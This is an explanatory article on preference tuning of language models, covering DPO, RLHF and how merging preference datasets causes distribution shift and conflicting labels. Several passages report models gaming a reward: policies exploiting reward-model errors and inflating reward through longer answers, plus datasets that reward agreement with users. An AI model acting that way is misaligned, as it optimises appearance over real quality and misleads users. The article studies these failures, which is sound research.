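# Distribution shift in aggregated preference datasets, and how robust alignment objectives are tested against it

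## How does a model learn from preference data, and what does it assume?

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better response in each pair, and training makes responses like it more likely. Developers often merge comparisons from many sources into one training set, called an aggregated preference dataset. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives in testing or use. A tuned model can perform much worse after such a shift, and researchers have designed training losses, called robust objectives, to limit the drop in performance.

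Preference tuning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, then rewards correct answers. Preference tuning is therefore used mostly where there is no correct answer to check against and human judgement is the only standard.

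### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user feels stressed at work and asks how to cope and stay productive. One response comforts the user, telling them that they are doing great and should breathe, take breaks and be kind to themselves. The other is practical and recommends setting priorities, taking breaks and talking to a manager. If the annotator prefers the comforting response, the label records that choice but not the reason for it.

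Learning from such labels requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Most preference tuning uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

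The margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. A margin of 0 means the preferred response had a 50% chance of being chosen, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference pairs alone cannot determine absolute scores.

The formula also gives each response one score for all annotators, which matters when a dataset mixes people with different tastes. If half the annotators strongly prefer a comforting response and the other half strongly prefer one with practical advice, the best-fitting margin between the two is zero, just as it would be if every annotator were indifferent.

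A reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, developers train it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss for a pair is close to zero when the margin is large and positive. When the model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the margin.

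### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The reward model is the first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their procedure became the standard one. They first trained GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written, then carried out two more steps.

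In the first step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking yields a preference pair for every two responses in it, and the researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to those pairs. In the second step, the policy, which is the language model being tuned, wrote responses to prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. Leaving aside some refinements, the policy $\pi$ maximises

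$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The basic method therefore already offers some protection against one kind of distribution shift.

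### Direct Preference Optimization and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can reach the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

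where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because there are far too many possible responses. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, and the term cancels. What remains, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ in training, is the implicit reward:

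$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

It is positive for a response that tuning has made more likely and negative for one that tuning has made less likely. Putting it in place of the score in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

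The stress example shows the arithmetic. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that, partway through training, the two models assign these log-probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting (preferred) | −70 | −66 | +4 | 0.4 |
| Practical (rejected) | −55 | −61 | −6 | −0.6 |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. The margin is now $0.4 - (-0.6) = 1.0$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the comforting response, and the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. DPO also weights each pair's update by the probability of the opposite preference under the current margin. This pair's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27, so updates now depend more on pairs that the policy still gets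 wrong. If the annotator had chosen the practical response, the same policy would have a loss of $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$.

### The assumption behind the losses

Both losses are averages over the training pairs, so a low loss reliably indicates a low loss on new pairs only if the new pairs come from the same distribution. Jian and Yang (2026) state in *TPO* that DPO implicitly assumes preferences follow the same distribution in training and deployment. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift more generally, as the case where training and test data are not independent draws from an identical distribution.

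A preference pair has several parts, and each can change separately. Jian and Yang treat the training data as a mixture of groups and factor the distribution within each group. Written as one product, the probability of drawing group $g$, prompt $x$, response pair $v$ and label $s$ is

$$P(g,x,v,s) = \alpha_g \; P_g(x) \; P_g(v \mid x) \; P_g(s \mid x, v).$$

The four factors are the shares of the groups, the prompts within a group, the responses offered for a prompt, and the labels given to those responses.

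A model's accuracy can change when **group shares** change, even if each group's questions and preferences stay the same. This can happen if a company collects preference pairs mostly from software developers and then sells its assistant to schools. If the model correctly predicts 80% of developers' choices and 60% of teachers', its accuracy is 78% when developers supply 90% of the pairs and 70% when each group supplies half.

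**Prompts** can change even when the users don't. The same students ask for help with essays during term and with job applications in the summer. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) created this kind of shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers had judged both sets, so a change of taste is unlikely to explain any loss of accuracy.

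**Responses.** Lambert contrasts two language models' answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model gives one plain sentence, while a newer one gives headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. A reward model trained on pairs of plain sentences has had little training in choosing between two structured guides. To isolate the effect of the responses, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses to them.

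**Labels.** The prompt and both responses stay the same, but the preference between them changes. Suppose 70% of the training annotators prefer the comforting reply to the stressed worker. The average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, where it equals 0.61. Among users of whom only 30% prefer comfort, the same margin gives an average loss of 0.95. An untuned policy, with a margin of zero, would have a loss of 0.69 in either population, so tuning raises the second population's loss on this pair.

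Labels can also change because the instructions to labellers change. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. To measure the effect of changing only the people, they also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the labellers who had supplied the training data. That is a small loss, but all of these people had passed the same screening test and worked on the same project, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reward model would predict the preferences of users in another country.

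In the usual vocabulary of machine learning, a change in prompts is a covariate shift, meaning a change in the inputs. A change in responses is also a covariate shift if the responses count as part of the input. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* calls a change in the verdict on a given pair "concept shift". It uses "label shift" for a different case, in which the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

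Prompts, response styles and labelling rules seldom change one at a time. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares several public preference datasets and finds large differences even within one broad category. Among the helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer3 has considerably longer prompts and preferred responses than Anthropic's. Among the harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF contrasts safer with less safe responses, while RAIL applies several criteria for responsible AI. A model that moves from one dataset to another therefore meets all three changes at once. If its accuracy falls, researchers can tell that the combined shift did harm, but not which change was responsible. Work on merged datasets has the same problem.

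### Shifts from outside and shifts from the policy itself

Xu and colleagues call shifts exogenous when they come from outside the training process, as with new users, new topics and changing tastes. Endogenous shifts arise because the policy being trained no longer matches the one that produced the data. The reward model is trained on responses from earlier models, but then scores responses from a policy that is being optimised to raise those scores. As the policy changes, it can produce responses on which the reward model is unreliable, and further optimisation then amplifies the errors.

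Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a bound on this effect. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution. The gap between the average reward that the model assigns to the policy's responses and the average they truly deserve is then at most

$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}} \cdot C_{\mathrm{pol}} \cdot \sqrt{L}.$$

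Both coefficients equal 1 when nothing has shifted. $C_{\mathrm{prompt}}$ grows as the prompts in use differ more from those annotators saw, and $C_{\mathrm{pol}}$ grows as the policy's responses differ more from those in the reward model's training data. $C_{\mathrm{pol}}$ is based on the ratio of each response's new probability to its old probability. It is the largest value, over all prompts, of the root mean square of this ratio over the old responses.

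Suppose the earlier models gave the stressed worker a comforting reply 10% of the time and a practical one 90% of the time, and tuning reverses the shares. The average squared ratio is $0.9^2/0.1 + 0.1^2/0.9 = 8.1$, and its square root is about 2.8. If no other prompt has a larger value and the prompts have not shifted, a typical reward error of 0.05 on the training responses could become an average error of up to 0.14 on the policy's own. The real error may be far smaller. The bound does not limit the error if the policy writes responses the earlier models could never have produced, and $L$ depends on true rewards that nobody observes.

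Besides using a KL penalty, developers can collect fresh labels. Ouyang and colleagues note that the two steps of RLHF can be repeated with new comparisons of responses from the current best policy, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so its loss doesn't include judgements of new responses the policy would write. The reference model may not match the data even before training begins, if the pairs in a public dataset came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses in this case, to bring it closer to the data.

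### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is a common measure of how well a model predicts preferences, before or after a shift. It is the share of preference pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built on this measure. To score a pair, a reward model is run on the prompt with each response separately. Random scoring gives 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 3.

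A policy trained with DPO has no scoring layer, so one scores responses with its implicit reward instead. To compute this, one adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) under both the policy and the reference model, then subtracts the reference total from the policy total. One can leave out the factor $\beta$ because it does not affect which response scores higher. In the worked example, the comforting response scores +4 and the practical one −6, which counts as a success. The procedure requires the exact reference model, which developers do not always release.

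A policy can succeed on this measure and still be more likely to write the rejected response. In the same example, the policy gives the comforting response a log-probability of −66 and the practical one −61, which makes the practical response about 150 times as likely. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. They argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. Most of the leading preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%.

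Even perfect training would not always close the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that it multiplies the reference model's odds on a pair by $(a/(1-a))^{1/\beta}$, where $a$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. With $a = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 4,800. The reference model in the example favours the practical response by more than three million to one, so a perfectly trained policy would still favour it by about 700 to one. Pairwise accuracy for a DPO-trained policy therefore measures whether tuning shifted the odds in the right direction, and it can be high even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

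Accuracy scores also have to be read against a ceiling below 100%, because people disagree about which response is better. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%, and InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy, so on a test with a ceiling of 70%, a fall from 70% to 65% removes a quarter of the model's gain over guessing.

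Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. On *RewardBench*, the DPO-trained model Tülu 2 70B scored 97.5% on basic chat comparisons and 52.8% on a collection of older preference test sets. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.9% and 74.3% on the same two parts. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B also outscored the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, 70.0% to 55.4%. These models were trained on different data, so the scores are not enough to conclude that the implicit reward causes the lower accuracy.

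Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of scorer on the same preference pairs, with three base models. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on test pairs from the training distribution, but in over 90% of those on pairs from other datasets. A test set drawn from the training data can therefore miss a consistent difference between two scorers that appears on other data.

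## How does merging preference datasets create a distribution shift?

Each group's share of an aggregated preference dataset depends on which sources the builders could find, how many pairs each source held and what the builders filtered out. The model's users will usually bring a different mix of requests and standards, so the group shares change between training and use. Merging also combines pairs that different people labelled under different instructions, usually without a record of who labelled which pair.

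### What the collections contain

UltraFeedback is often included in larger collections, but it is itself a mixture. The *UltraFeedback* project page lists six sources for its 64,000 or so prompts: UltraChat, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, TruthfulQA, FalseQA and FLAN. They range from people's conversations with ChatGPT to test questions about common misconceptions. As *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains, the builders randomly picked four models from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt, which gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then rated every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The ratings yield about 340,000 preference pairs, none labelled by a person.

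Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K is smaller and mixes several kinds of labeller. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, built it from seven public datasets, four of which belong to one family called Magpie:

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People | 690 |
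| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 222 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People | 350 |
| Magpie | 59,539 | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models | ArmoRM | 625 |

People labeled only 17% of these pairs, while the reward model ArmoRM labeled 73%. ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair.

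LLM Blender's Unified-Feedback, available on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, is much larger, with 1.79 million rows. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on samples of 400,000 and 40,000 pairs from it and held back 8,000 as their in-distribution test. A good score on those 8,000 pairs indicates that a model has learned this particular mix of data, so the researchers used three separate datasets for out-of-distribution tests.

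The largest of these collections is SynPref-40M. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They began with about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels by hand, and language models labelled similar pairs using the checked examples as a guide. Reward models and language models then filtered and relabelled the remaining tens of millions without further human work.

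### Source sizes set the weights

Reward-model training and DPO both average the loss over pairs. If source $k$ supplies $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs and the model's average loss on that source is $\mathcal{L}_k$, the loss on the merged dataset is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_k.$$

A source with ten times as many pairs gets ten times the weight, regardless of how much its prompts matter to users.

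The number of pairs a dataset adds to a merged set often depends on how its builders paired the responses. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model trained on 749,702 pairs. Of these, 45% came from the UltraFeedback dataset, 26% from the Reddit comment comparisons in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), 16% from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 12% from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. A second version of UltraFeedback keeps only one pair per prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it pairs the top-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random, and has about 61,000 training pairs. Using that version in the same mix would cut UltraFeedback's share from 45% to 13% and raise SHP's from 26% to 42%, without changing any prompt or rating.

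Other datasets also produce several pairs per prompt. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose the best of four responses, so each choice becomes three pairs. Figures in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) imply about three pairs per prompt for SHP, but about one for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness.

Some prompts also appear more than once in a mixture. Lin and colleagues list HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback among the prompt sources for Nectar, another preference dataset. If a builder merges all three without removing duplicates, the shared prompts get extra weight that can't be seen from the sizes of the datasets.

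Filtering can change the proportions drastically. Magpie made up about 93% of the pool for Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K before filtering, and Liu and colleagues worried that it would dominate the other sources. They kept the top-scoring 30% of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of its other pairs. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They judged this to be a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores. The final dataset kept 42 of that model's 98,000 pairs. Mathematics problems from Magpie alone make up 36% of the final dataset, a much larger share than most assistants would receive in use.

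Builders can also set the dataset sizes directly. For one comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) cut HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each, the size of its version of UltraFeedback. Equal sizes give each dataset equal weight, which may not match the mix of requests users make. Some of the robust objectives discussed later adjust the weights during training instead.

Experiments confirm that the choice of source affects what a model learns. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets by running DPO on the same models with the same settings. Requests for information make up 51% of the prompts in HelpSteer and 37% in the ORPO dataset, where another 29% are mathematics. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming. Training a Llama 3.1 8B model on it raised the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58%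 to 71%, but lowered it on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, from 55% to 45%.

The researchers then built their own mixture, keeping well-written prompts whose labels agreed with a reward model. Compared with TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, their first version of 170,000 pairs raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 57% to 61% but lowered its scores on coding and on following instructions. A filter meant to improve quality can also change the mix of tasks, and here information requests had fallen from 49% of the data to 29%. After the researchers added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding and 3,000 on information and reasoning, the model scored higher than TuluDPO's on both coding and following instructions, though by only one or two points.

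### Labelling rules conflict

A merged dataset can contain opposite preferences for the same kind of request. When Liu and colleagues turned WildGuardMix into preference pairs, they marked the refusal as the better response to every harmful prompt. On Chatbot Arena, a public site also known as LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that refusing a request there lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters chose the unsafe alternative.

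Movva and colleagues found such conflicts without deciding in advance what to look for. For each dataset, they trained a small network to break down the difference between two responses into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. To compare datasets, they used another model to check 10,000 pairs from each for selected features.

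Flippant jokes correlated with preferred responses on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but with rejected ones in HH-RLHF. A critical tone that stressed harmful consequences correlated with preferred responses on Reddit but with rejected ones in Community Alignment. The described feature may not be what influenced the annotators, but a model can learn the correlation either way.

A small number of labels can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, a model trained on the modified data scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test.

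Datasets also differ in how far they reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, this gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

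The researchers suggest that the instructions explain part of this contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters pick what they personally like, HH-RLHF's paid workers imagine themselves as the user, and Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values. The responses also matter, because both were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, which gave annotators fewer chances to favour the more or less agreeable one. When such ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. A difference remains, but the data are not enough to separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of the people and the responses.

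One way to look for conflicts is to apply a single judge to every source. Djuhera and colleagues scored their five datasets with one reward model and found that it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of them. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation. The reward model was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so not all the disagreements are labelling errors. Discarding every pair where the model disagrees with the label makes the labels more consistent by making them conform to the model's standards. SynPref-40M's relabelling carries the same risk on a larger scale, although human labels guided its models.

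### Each source carries its own regularities

Even when two datasets share a standard, their preferred and rejected responses can differ in ways unrelated to it. Length is the best-known example. *RLHF Workflow* reports that preferred responses in HH-RLHF average 82 tokens and rejected ones 74, while in SHP the averages are 174 and 89. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured HH-RLHF in characters and found a smaller gap, 956 to 940. Length therefore predicts the preferred response much better in SHP than in HH-RLHF, and a model trained on both can learn a preference for length that suits neither.

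The pattern extends beyond these two datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly annotators prefer various traits, with zero meaning no preference. Verbosity scored 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and other topics, and 0.16 in Chatbot Arena data. Politeness scored about 0.15 in MultiPref and PRISM and almost zero in Chatbot Arena. Training can then exaggerate the preference for verbosity. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined policies trained with reinforcement learning on two datasets, one with human labels and one with synthetic ones, and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers.

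Some patterns in a dataset are accidents of how it was made. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in one Magpie source of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, every rejected response contained a stray formatting token that none of the preferred responses had. That source made up about 30% of the dataset and consisted mostly of mathematics and coding. A reward model could label all of its pairs correctly just by looking for the token, and would then have learned nothing useful for responses that lack it. *RM-R1* removed the whole source from its training data.

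How a dataset's responses are generated also limits which preferences its labels can reveal. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers reflecting diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Adding more PRISM labels would therefore do little to teach a model which content people prefer.

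A pattern in preference data can also mislead because of the prompts it comes from. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, even though three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data may learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user has asked about it.

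### The source and the annotator disappear

PRISM and Community Alignment both store extensive information about their annotators. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM's annotators rate each response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's choose one of four responses. Converting these records to preference pairs removes the annotator's identity and the size of the difference between ratings, so ratings of 51 and 50 produce the same label as ratings of 100 and 1.

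That loss matters if annotators disagree consistently, because without annotator records a minority's preferences can't be distinguished from mistakes. Community Alignment's labels favour bulleted lists over paragraphs by a wide margin, but Movva and colleagues used the annotator records to estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity, the source's labelling rule or even the annotator's mood. Let $z$ stand for the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ for the value of response $a$ in that context. Over all contexts, $a$ wins against $b$ in a share of comparisons equal to

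$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[u(a,z) = u(b,z)].$$

The Borda count of a response is its average share of wins against the responses in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons between these responses ranks them in order of their Borda counts.

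The reason lies in the condition for minimising the loss. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged, which requires for every response $a$ that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The right side is the sum of $a$'s win shares in the data, and the left side is the fitted model's prediction of that sum. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, to include a comparison of $a$ with itself, turns the left side into $\sum_b \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$. This is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher total must have a higher score. The proof also holds when training includes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a minimum exists.

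### An example with three responses

Return to the user who feels stressed at work, and suppose there are now three possible responses. A lists practical steps, B gives practical steps with some comfort, and C offers comfort alone. Annotators from one source, who make up 60% of the total, rank them A, B, C. The remaining 40%, from another source, rank them B, C, A. Each response's wins are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
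|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, so it gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A scores lower because the minority rank it last, whereas nobody ranks B last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these numbers gives B a margin of about 0.31 over A. The model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Its ranking of B, A, C has the lowest training loss but a pairwise accuracy of 67%, compared with 73% for A, B, C.

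If the first source instead supplies 70% of the annotators, the totals become 1.4 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.3 for C, and A wins. A overtakes B when the first source's share passes two-thirds. A also wins if the shares stay at 60% and 40% but C is removed, since the totals are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A builder who adds more data from one source, or stops using a language model that wrote a certain kind of response, can therefore reverse what the reward model learns even if no annotator's opinion changes.

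Annotators can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count. If the majority in the first version of the example falsely ranked C above B, B's total would drop to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2.

Labels that record only the order of two responses also leave out how strongly people prefer one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some poorer students miss information that could decide whether they can afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even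 with unlimited data. The ranking is recoverable under stronger assumptions, for example if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response.

### How far the theorem applies to merged data

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn uniformly from all pairs in a fixed set of responses, and a model free to give each response any score. It also assumes that the same mixture of hidden contexts applies to every pair. Merged datasets break these conditions. Annotators for one source seldom see the responses in another, and the one-pair version of UltraFeedback never compares two of the lower-rated responses with each other. Many prompts have only two responses, and Borda count is then the same as a majority vote. A real reward model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem is therefore more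 useful as evidence that merging can reverse preferences than for predicting which ones a given mixture will reverse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real merger by training one reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, one on its harmlessness labels and one on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model's accuracy was 72.6%, the harmlessness model's 49.5% and the combined model's 68.2%.

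The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but lost much of the harmlessness model's resistance to jailbreaks. Borda count would suggest an intermediate result like this, but other ways of averaging the two standards could also produce it. An artificial problem with known values tested the theorem more directly, and there the learned scores followed the Borda count and differed from the average value.

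The researchers could also detect the merger without being told which part each pair came from. They trained models to output a range of possible scores for each response, and measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data indicates that information missing from the model's input affected the labels, but it does not identify or restore that information.

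## Why can a preference-tuned model fail on unfamiliar data?

Merging datasets can introduce contradictory labels, but a model can also fail after training on consistent ones. Several reward functions may fit the same labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, small changes in strong preferences can cause large changes in other predictions, and the DPO loss sets no limit on the margin between preferred and rejected responses. Tuning also moves the policy towards responses that no annotator compared. Researchers have proved parts of this in simplified settings and observed others in experiments. How much each mechanism contributes to the failures of deployed models is still mostly conjecture.

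### Several rewards can fit the same data

Suppose the longer response is always the correct one in a training set. A simple reward model scores each response by adding a weight for correctness to a weight for being the longer of the two. On every training pair, the margin is the sum of the two weights, so the loss depends only on that sum:

| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Margin in training | Margin when the correct response is shorter | Accuracy on those pairs |
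|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0% |

All four models have a training accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.05. Neither more preference pairs of the same kind nor a test set drawn from the same source can distinguish them.

The training procedure then determines which model results. Gradient descent starting from zero changes each weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. If length differs twice as much as correctness in the model's representation, length gets twice the weight and contributes four times as much to the margin. The model is then wrong on every pair in which the correct response is shorter.

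The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more realistic example. If every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse rules about format or refusal but nothing about subtle factual errors.

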